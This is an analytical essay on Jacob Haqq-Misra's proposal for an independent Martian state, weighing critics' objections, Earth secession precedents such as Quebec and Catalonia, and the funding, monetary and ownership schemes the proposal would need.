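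Salmeri also worries that passengers would depend on SpaceX for their air and their way home, so they could hardly negotiate principles with it as equals. This is a bigger problem for the Starlink clause than for Haqq-Misra's model. The clause would remove governments but leave the company with its property, whereas the gift rule would also take the habitat and the rockets away from the company.

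Salmeri also objects to both on the grounds that nobody can impose independence in advance, because a young settlement needs outside authority to protect people's basic rights. He would delay independence until the settlement had working institutions and a balanced division of powers.

### Who would make Earth stay out?

Haqq-Misra expects new space treaties to fail, so he cannot rely on one to protect Mars. National law is the obvious substitute. The United States already has to authorise its companies' activities in space, and it could require any company licensed to build a settlement to give up its equipment and not trade. China could pass a similar law, but either country could repeal its law as soon as Mars had something worth buying. Parkita notes that even the Outer Space Treaty lets a member leave on one year's notice.

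Governments would also be tempted to cheat. If the United States, Europe and India kept to the trade ban and China did not, Chinese companies would be the only ones doing business with Mars. They would have more influence there than if everybody traded, which would give the other governments a reason to drop the ban. One country's absence could do less harm to the shared model, because the remaining settlements could still follow its rules among themselves.

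Weird Things' *we pledge allegiance to the independent martian federation?* (2015), a blog post, questions whether settlers could enforce the land rule without armed forces. It argues that the rule would encourage them to arm themselves, and that a government tired of supporting armed "freeloaders" might annex the settlement in a short war.

Distance makes an invasion less likely, since ships can generally make the trip only every 26 months. Zhu and Haqq-Misra expect a government facing an unwanted declaration of independence to impose sanctions, launch cyberattacks or disable satellites instead. If the settlement needed spare parts from Earth, the government could more simply cancel the next shipment.

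### Money, tyrants and identity

The same dependence raises a financial objection. Popular Science doubts that nations or companies would support the plan without a financial incentive, and notes that sending a pound of supplies to the International Space Station, a much easier trip, cost about $10,000 at the time. Weird Things argues that a settlement would become independent sooner by selling technology and research to Earth. Haqq-Misra largely accepts the financial objection. He says the model needs a benefactor with long-term altruistic aims, and he told Popular Science he did not expect anyone to take up the idea soon. He hoped it would get people to think further ahead.

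The trade ban could be awkward to apply to software. Weird Things raises the example of programs that companies on Earth update over the internet. A free update would presumably count as a gift, but paying for one would break the ban. The settlers would therefore rely on companies to fix faults in their life-support software indefinitely and without payment.

The blog's author also fears that isolation could let a "megalomaniac" take over a settlement, while outsiders who could help the opposition would have a legal duty to stay away. The five requirements include no exception for a rescue. Settlers could not appeal to their old governments, because they would have given up their citizenship, and they would have no property on Earth to go back to.

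In the 2024 paper, Haqq-Misra proposes that all Martians own a share of the infrastructure, so that a few people could not monopolise the air supply. Shared ownership would help protect residents from an exploitative owner, but it would do little against an armed group that seized the control room. A right to return to Earth and regain citizenship there would also be useful, provided that ships were available. It would interfere little with the experiment, since people who left would no longer be part of it.

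Critics also doubt that a legal declaration can make anyone a Martian. Weird Things expects a distinct culture to take about a century and several generations to develop, during which settlers will talk to people on Earth every day. Von der Dunk thinks American settlers will keep considering themselves American until they get tired of paying American taxes.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because immigrants on Earth often take a new citizenship long before they feel at home, and the 2014 essay predicts only that scattered settlements will "slowly transform" into a civilization. Loyalty still matters for the model, because settlers who felt American could do favours for the United States without holding its passport. Zhu and Haqq-Misra also expect new arrivals to find it hard to invent new forms of government from the outset.

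### Settler colonialism without natives

Clemens Six, in *A Bright Future for Settler Colonialism?*, objects to the aim itself. He cites pages 14 and 15 of *Sovereign Mars*, where Haqq-Misra criticises the word "colonisation" for implying the repression of indigenous people, when space has none. Six replies that this confuses the means of settler colonialism with its end. In his account, settlers wanted supposedly empty land on which to build an ideal society, and they killed or displaced people to get it. Mars offers such land with no inhabitants to remove. Six also counts absolute sovereignty and a new civilization among settlers' dreams, and Haqq-Misra's model promises both.

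The resemblance to settler colonialism is real, but it does not show that settling Mars would be wrong. The worst thing about settler colonialism was what it did to the people who already lived on the land, so the case against settling an empty planet has to rest on other harms. Six suggests that life in cramped quarters could damage settlers psychologically, and that dreams of escape could distract people from preventing collapse on Earth. He also expects companies to extract resources without limit, but this objection applies less to Haqq-Misra's model, which bars people on Earth from acquiring wealth on Mars. His stronger objection is that relations between planetary states may not be peaceful, since they could fight over resources like any other states.

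One of his historical parallels, the colony of Georgia, raises a different problem. It began in 1732 as a social experiment whose founders hoped to create a perfect society. Its trustees in London banned slavery and limited how much land a settler could hold. Many settlers resented these rules, and both were gone by 1751.

Martians might come to resent the trade ban in the same way. Sovereignty would normally include deciding whom to trade with, so it is hard to see why they should need anyone's permission to end the ban. Haqq-Misra leaves open who would decide when the two economies could rejoin. If the Martians decide, the isolation lasts only as long as they want it, but if Earth does, Mars is not fully sovereign.

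### Independence first, or a vote later?

The Strategy Bridge's *A Case for Martian Independence* also argues for independence from the start, on legal, strategic and philosophical grounds, at a time when companies seem to be replacing governments as the main force in space. In 2025, however, Haqq-Misra and Roxanne Ruixian Zhu examined the later route that his 2014 essay had rejected, in which settlers would begin under a host nation and might eventually vote to leave it. They compared three movements on Earth.

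Quebec has held two votes on sovereignty. In 1980, 59.56% of voters rejected a plan for political sovereignty with continued economic ties to Canada. In 1995, voters rejected sovereignty again, by only 1.16 percentage points. Zhu and Haqq-Misra call the movement partly successful because Quebec gained more recognition within Canada, including a 2006 House of Commons resolution recognizing that the Québécois form a nation "within a united Canada".

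Catalonia voted on independence in 2017 in defiance of Spain's constitution. About 90% of those who took part voted for it, but many opponents stayed at home and turnout was only about 43%. The Spanish government sent police to stop the vote and later suspended the region's autonomy.

Zhu and Haqq-Misra see a parallel between the Greater Idaho movement and settlers in a shared base who want to switch from one country's jurisdiction to another's. The movement wants to move all or part of 17 conservative counties from Oregon into Idaho. In May 2024 Crook County backed the idea with 53% of the vote, and Idaho's lower house had already passed a non-binding measure in favour of talks, but Oregon is likely to object.

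None of these votes changed a border. Norway, which the authors mention briefly, is a more encouraging precedent, because Sweden recognised its independence after a referendum in 1905.

Zhu and Haqq-Misra recommend that governments agree on the conditions for autonomy or independence in advance, ideally before anyone lives in space long-term. They also suggest transferring powers in stages. A settlement that had run its oxygen system reliably for ten years, for example, could automatically gain the right to adjust its local taxes. They consider Canada's approach the best one to copy.

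### What Canada's law requires

Their account of Canada contains an error that matters for this advice. They say the Clarity Act, which Canada passed after the 1995 vote, set a threshold of 50% plus one. The act, the Government of Canada's *An Act to give effect to the requirement for clarity* (2000), requires a "clear majority" and gives no figure. After a vote, the House of Commons decides whether the majority was clear, based on its size, the turnout and anything else the House considers relevant.

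The House also has 30 days to judge the question after a province publishes it. It must reject a question that is only about a mandate to negotiate, or one that obscures the choice by adding a partnership with Canada. In 1980 Quebec asked voters for a mandate to negotiate, so its question would have failed. Even after a clear vote, secession would need a constitutional amendment and talks with every province.

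The threshold of 50% plus one comes from Quebec's Bill 99. Zhu and Haqq-Misra describe the bill as a federal law, but Quebec's legislature passed it in response to the federal Clarity Act, as Gazette officielle du Québec's *An Act respecting the exercise of the fundamental rights and prerogatives* (2000) shows. Under Bill 99, no other parliament can limit Quebec's right to decide its future. If 51% voted to leave, independence would win under Quebec's law, but the Clarity Act would still allow the Canadian government to refuse to negotiate.

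Quebec has not settled the matter either. Its legislature never accepted the constitution of 1982, according to the preamble of Bill 99, although the authors suggest the matter is settled when they write that Quebec abandoned full independence and agreed to sign the federal constitution. In October 2026 voters elected a minority government of the pro-independence Parti Québécois, which opens the way to a third referendum, according to The Canadian Press' *Five takeways from Quebec election as Parti Québécois forms minority government* (2026). The party's leader had promised to pursue one even without a majority, according to The Canadian Press' *PQ Leader pledges to pursue referendum whether 'in a minority or majority'* (2026). Policy Options' *Why Canada should amend the Clarity Act before a Quebec referendum* (2026) proposes five changes to help Parliament respond in time.

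Canada's experience therefore supports setting conditions early, but it is a poor model for how to write them. An agreement for Mars would need an exact threshold and a judge other than the host government, because that government would be a party to the dispute. It would also need a rule on who may vote, because the host could otherwise change the result by sending more settlers.

The Canadian Supreme Court's opinion also casts doubt on Salmeri's view that a Martian city of a million people would certainly be entitled to independence. The court found that Quebec, which has several million people, had no right under international law to secede unilaterally. A written agreement would protect settlers who wanted the option of independence better than a general appeal to self-determination.

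A promised vote on independence would answer some objections to the five requirements. Investors could earn a return before the vote, and the settlers would have time to build institutions. It would also need less cooperation on Earth, since only the host nation would have to keep its word, whereas the trade ban depends on every major spacefaring power. But the host could still break its promise, and Zhu and Haqq-Misra expect states that have invested heavily in Mars to be reluctant to give it up. That was Haqq-Misra's reason in 2014 for wanting independence first.

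## Keeping a settlement going for centuries: survival, funding and money

Legal independence would mean little to settlers who needed supplies from Earth to survive. That dependence would also prevent Mars from protecting humanity, which is Haqq-Misra's second reason for living in space. The catastrophes he has in mind include climate change, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, pandemics and malevolent artificial intelligence. If one of them destroyed civilization on Earth, people on Mars could survive only if they could already make everything they needed. A settlement that relied on imported air filters or medicines would die out after a missed delivery or two.

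A Mars settlement would help more against some dangers on this list than others. After a nuclear war or severe climate change, Earth would still have breathable air and liquid water, so survivors on a remote island would probably be better off than the Martians. Mars is most useful against something that kills everybody on Earth, such as a very large asteroid. The settlement could also escape a pandemic, because the months-long voyage would act as a quarantine, but a hostile AI might follow people there.

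In *Can Deep Altruism Sustain Space Settlement?*, Haqq-Misra writes that a settlement would have to last more than a thousand years to demonstrate its autonomy. That is a stricter test than the survival argument requires. A settlement that went ten years without deliveries, with emergency stores in orbit in case the trial failed, would already have shown most of what matters for survival.

### Could settlement cause the disaster?

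Daniel Deudney, a scholar of international relations, argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that settling space would make human extinction more likely. Crawford (2022) summarises and replies to his argument in *Brightening the Skies*. Deudney supports asteroid defence, space science and satellites that check whether countries keep to treaties, but opposes colonies, mining and large construction projects in space. He warns that settlements might go to war with one another or with Earth, and that somebody might steer an asteroid into an enemy's planet. In the distant future, settlers might evolve into beings who had little in common with humans and no reason to spare them. According to a critical reply in The Space Review, Deudney puts settlement in the same category as nuclear war.

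Deudney also fears for freedom on Earth. A world government with no outside enemies would have little reason to arm itself or restrict its citizens, but an independent Mars could be such an enemy. He told Crawford that he wanted to postpone settlement for "at least the next several centuries", not rule it out for ever.

The use of asteroids as weapons is a serious problem for the sovereign Mars model. Today, a government that sent a very large asteroid towards Earth would be killing its own people. A self-sufficient Mars would survive the impact, so its self-sufficiency would make it a more dangerous enemy as well as a good refuge. Smaller asteroids are a threat even without a settlement, since one could destroy a country and leave its attacker unharmed. McKenna (2021) points out in *In Search of Global Security* that Deudney wants countries to develop asteroid deflection together but also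 warns that it could become the most powerful weapon ever devised.

Crawford shares many of Deudney's fears but blames the lack of any authority above independent states, which already exposes people to nuclear war. He wants a federal world government that handles only what countries cannot handle alone, and he would put every settlement under it from its founding. His model is the United States, which has added 37 states to the original thirteen and fought one civil war. He doesn't think distance would prevent such a federation, because a message takes at most about 20 minutes to reach Mars, while one from New Hampshire to Georgia in 1787 might have taken weeks.

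Governing requires enforcement as well as communication, though. If a Martian governor cancelled an election, a federal court on Earth could order a new one within the hour, but it might have to wait two years for a ship to carry anyone there to enforce the order.

Deudney thinks that people who cannot restrain one another on Earth are even less likely to manage it in space, while Crawford thinks that people who learn to do it on Earth can also do it in space. Both could be right, and their main disagreement is about timing. Crawford expects world government and settlement to develop together over the next century or so, and he worries that a long delay could deprive humanity of its chance to leave Earth. His solution would save space settlement but not a sovereign Mars, and it requires the kind of world authority that Haqq-Misra's pragmatic constraints rule out.

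McKenna also finds *Dark Skies* too pessimistic, although his essay is mostly about weapons near Earth. He is encouraged by the treaties that followed an American nuclear test in 1962. The 1.4-megaton bomb exploded 400 km above the ground, and at least six satellites failed in the following months, including Britain's first. In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in space. The Outer Space Treaty then banned nuclear weapons from orbit. McKenna would build on these treaties with a United Nations space agency and a "Space Guard".

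The United States and the Soviet Union restrained themselves in the 1960s partly because each had satellites and cities to lose. Earth and Mars would also need something both feared losing. Trade is the obvious candidate, but the sovereign Mars model forbids it.

Ćirković (2022), in *The nutshell kings*, argues against delaying space settlement. There will always be problems on Earth, he says, so people who want to solve them first will never leave. If settlement makes extinction less likely, he thinks postponing it is as irresponsible as postponing action on climate change. Deudney, however, disputes that settlement makes extinction less likely. Ćirković is more convincing when he says that the case for settling space does not depend on Mars, because people could also live in artificial habitats or inside asteroids.

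### The three hard constraints

The last chapter of *Sovereign Mars* sets three hard constraints, which Haqq-Misra reprinted in 2024, on any government for Mars. The first is technical capability: settlers must be able to build and run the equipment their system of government depends on. The second is political feasibility, which requires a believable route from the present interests of governments and companies to the proposed arrangement. The third is long-term sustainability. Settlers must keep consumption within the settlement's carrying capacity, the largest population that its life support and resources can sustain.

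Political feasibility is a less fixed constraint than the other two, because governments can change their policies but not how much oxygen people need. Haqq-Misra allows for radical political change as long as somebody can explain how it might happen.

The sovereign Mars model does badly here. In his 2025 summary, Haqq-Misra says that even the most idealistic models must face the hard constraints, and admits that this one may never be put into practice. He has not explained what would lead the United States and China to give up their influence over settlements they had paid for. By his own standard, the model is not viable until somebody explains this.

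A young settlement could not make its own computer chips, and the trade ban would stop it from buying them. The model would be workable only once Mars had enough people and factories to do without Earth, or for as long as donors kept sending gifts.

Keeping a Martian settlement sustainable would give its government a great deal of power. In a settlement with no room to grow, births and arrivals must not exceed deaths and departures. Settlers would therefore have to turn newcomers away, and perhaps limit births, until they had built more living space.

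### Who works for people a thousand years away?

A settlement that takes centuries to become self-sufficient needs supporters who will never see the result. They would have to be motivated by what Haqq-Misra calls deep altruism, which he compares to burying a time capsule for people to open in several thousand years. Whoever buries it cannot expect anything in return, even for their grandchildren.

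To find out whether people can keep such work going, he ranks long projects by the value they produce. Cultural value, at the bottom, comes from preserving traditions and works of art. Structural value comes from buildings and other engineering, and informational value, at the top, comes from knowledge that helps later generations solve problems. He then sorts the projects by how long they took or have lasted:

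| Timescale | Length | Haqq-Misra's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Generational | 10–100 years | *The Lord of the Rings* (12 years), the Great Pyramid (about 20), the Human Genome Project (13) |
| Intergenerational | 100–1,000 years | the Tower of Pisa (199 years), the Library of Congress (over 200), Oxford University (nearly 1,000) |
| Deep time | over 1,000 years | Stonehenge (about 1,500 years), the Great Wall of China (about 2,000), the family tree of Confucius (2,500) |

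The deep-time examples are all cultural or structural. Haqq-Misra concludes that "few, if any" human projects have produced informational value for more than a thousand years, so a lasting settlement in space would be the first deliberate attempt to do so.

Haqq-Misra chose the examples as illustrations, and some are doubtful. Several dynasties with different enemies built the Great Wall, so it is hard to call it one project. The empty category also has at least one good candidate. Chinese court astronomers recorded comets and new stars for about two thousand years, and scientists still use their records to study old supernovae.

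Those astronomers worked for emperors who wanted to know what the sky foretold, so their work was not deep altruism. Oxford has likewise survived by being useful to each generation of students and patrons, without its members having to make sacrifices for people in the year 3000. This suggests that a settlement would last longer if it benefited its supporters in their own lifetimes.

Haqq-Misra calls the alternative to deep altruism "deep egoism", meaning long-term investment to benefit oneself, one's family, colleagues and descendants. An example would be an asteroid-mining company that hoped to make its investors' heirs rich. He accepts that this motive could support a settlement for a long time and will probably drive much of the early activity in space. Its weakness is that investors leave when the returns stop. His paper names two asteroid-mining companies, Planetary Resources and Deep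 Space Industries, among those planning missions, but both had been sold by early 2019.

### Could a patron pay without being in charge?

Haqq-Misra names Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos as rich people with ambitions they will not live to see completed. Bezos is paying for a clock meant to run for 10,000 years. The clock's founders are still alive, but the difficult part of such a project comes when they die. A patron of Mars would need successors who shared the original aim and a source of money that outlasted them all.

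The world's richest people could afford to keep a small settlement supplied. Suppose each of 100 settlers needs a tonne of imports every 26 months. At $10,000 a pound, the old price of deliveries to the International Space Station, transport would cost about $2.2 billion per delivery, or $1 billion a year. An endowment that earned 3% a year after inflation would have to hold about $34 billion to cover this. Mars is much harder to reach than the station, but future rockets may be cheaper, so the true figure could be several times lower or several times higher, which would still be within their means.

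Preventing a patron from controlling the settlers is harder. Under the gift rule, a patron could still cancel the next shipment, so settlers who needed it would take the patron's opinions into account even if nobody on Earth had the right to give them orders.

A patron could reduce this power by putting the money into a trust with a fixed duty to send supplies. The trustees would still decide what to send, and they might disagree with the settlers about what was essential. Several independent trusts would be safer, because settlers who offended one could turn to the others.

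Haqq-Misra also suggests raising money from the public through crowdfunding or lottery bonds, which pay investors a return while giving a project a steady income. Many small donors would find it hard to act together against the settlers. Bondholders would expect to be paid, though, and because Mars could not owe Earth anything, their returns would have to come from investments on Earth.

### Money for a hundred people

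Haqq-Misra's 2024 paper describes how an independent Martian economy could work. It begins with full-reserve banking, a Depression-era reform that he expects bankers on Earth to resist. Today, a bank that receives a $100 deposit might keep $10 and lend $90. The depositor still has $100 to spend and the borrower has $90, so the bank has added $90 to the money supply. If all the depositors want their cash at once, the bank cannot pay them all. A full-reserve bank keeps the whole $100 and can lend only its own money or savings that customers have agreed to lock away.

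A politically independent Money Authority would issue all the currency on Mars and tie the amount to carrying capacity. Banks would need to hold full reserves, because otherwise their lending would change the amount of money whatever the Authority did.

Haqq-Misra gives the example of a settlement for 100 people that can make enough air for 200 to 400, in case some of its machines fail. If the Authority issued 1,000 credits per person, a figure invented here for illustration, the settlement would have 100,000 credits. If the settlers then built homes and life support for 50 more people, the Authority would issue another 50,000.

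The Authority would have to ignore spare air capacity when deciding how many credits to issue. If it counted every person the machines could keep breathing, it would issue between 200,000 and 400,000 credits with no more food or housing to buy, and prices could double or quadruple. It would also have to withdraw money during an emergency when a backup machine broke down.

The amount of currency is less clear when the settlement is not full, because Haqq-Misra ties it to capacity in one place and to total population in another. With 80 residents in a settlement built for 100, the first rule gives 100,000 credits and the second gives 80,000. The difference would matter whenever a new habitat opened before its residents arrived, because under the first rule there would be more money to buy the same goods.

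Neither rule guarantees the stable prices that the American economists wanted. If better greenhouses doubled the harvest while the population stayed the same, food would become much cheaper. The settlers might not mind, but anyone who had borrowed to build a greenhouse would have to repay the loan out of lower earnings. A Money Authority that tracked prices as well as population would keep prices more stable.

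### A share for every citizen

The second part of the model comes from *The Capitalist Manifesto* (1958) by Louis Kelso and Mortimer Adler. They wanted nearly everyone to own some capital, meaning property that produces income, so that people could live partly on dividends and rent. They preferred this to taxing the rich and handing out the proceeds, which they thought concentrated power in the government. They also held that nobody should own so much that others could not earn a living.

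All citizens of Mars would share ownership of the infrastructure, so each person in a settlement of 100 might own 1% of the air plant. This suits life support well because the owners would also be the only customers and could not profit from overcharging themselves. But they might vote to keep the price of air too low to cover repairs.

New citizens, including babies, would receive a share too. Unless the settlement also grew, each new citizen would reduce everyone else's share, which would give existing owners another reason to keep people out.

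Haqq-Misra also says that some people could lose their capital through bad luck or poor management and have to live on wages. That conflicts with his condition that every citizen is an owner. Martians could avoid the problem by banning the sale of shares in life support and allowing ordinary trade in everything else.

### Buying what Mars cannot make

Settlers could not use Martian money to buy goods such as computer chips from Earth, because it would be worthless there by design. They also could not borrow from Earth or own anything there. For these goods, they would have to rely on gifts, on whatever new settlers brought with them, and on tourists.

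A tourist would buy an all-inclusive trip from a company on Earth with Earth money. The company would load the ship with enough goods to exchange for its customers' food, lodging and souvenirs. The Martians would value the goods in their own currency, but no money would change hands. Prices on Mars would fall because the supply of goods would rise without an increase in the supply of money.

This is effectively trade, because the company would profit on Earth by selling Martian hospitality, despite the trade ban. Haqq-Misra calls tourism an exception and would let the Martians limit it. But if the tourist ships were the only dependable source of medicine, the Martians could not easily turn them away, and the company would have much the same power over them as a patron would.

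Tourists would also be expensive to host. Because of the way the planets move, the most economical round trips involve a stay of well over a year on Mars. Ten tourists would add 10 percent to the population of a settlement built for 100 people, and they would use capacity it keeps in reserve for emergencies. The settlement would benefit economically only if the goods they brought were worth more than everything they used.

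The economy could therefore run a settlement that already made its own necessities, but it has no reliable way to supply them. Haqq-Misra concedes that a combined economy might help Mars develop faster, and thinks any separation would more likely come much later. A later separation would suit the survival argument better, since settlers could buy machinery before becoming independent.

The trade ban does have the advantage of pushing settlers to make their own chips, which they might never learn to do if they could always import cheap ones. A prosperous Mars that still depended on Earth would be no use as a refuge. Stockpiles and a planned reduction in imports would deal with that dependence at less risk than a ban from the first day.

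### Reviews of the book

Steven Dick, a former chief historian of NASA, calls Haqq-Misra's book "a significant contribution" to the sparse literature on space exploration and society in an endorsement included in the publisher's description. Dick also reviewed the book and used nearly the same phrase, so the endorsement and the review should count as one favourable opinion. He finds the book even-handed. In his reading, Haqq-Misra does not choose between a shared and a sovereign Mars, or take a position on whether people should settle there permanently.

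The publisher presents the book as less neutral, saying it proposes that Mars "would serve humankind best as an independent planetary state". The 2025 summary helps reconcile the two accounts, because in it Haqq-Misra expects pragmatic models to be the most likely to succeed and offers independence as an ideal. His doubt about permanent settlement is harder to reconcile with the survival argument, because a temporary base cannot be a refuge.
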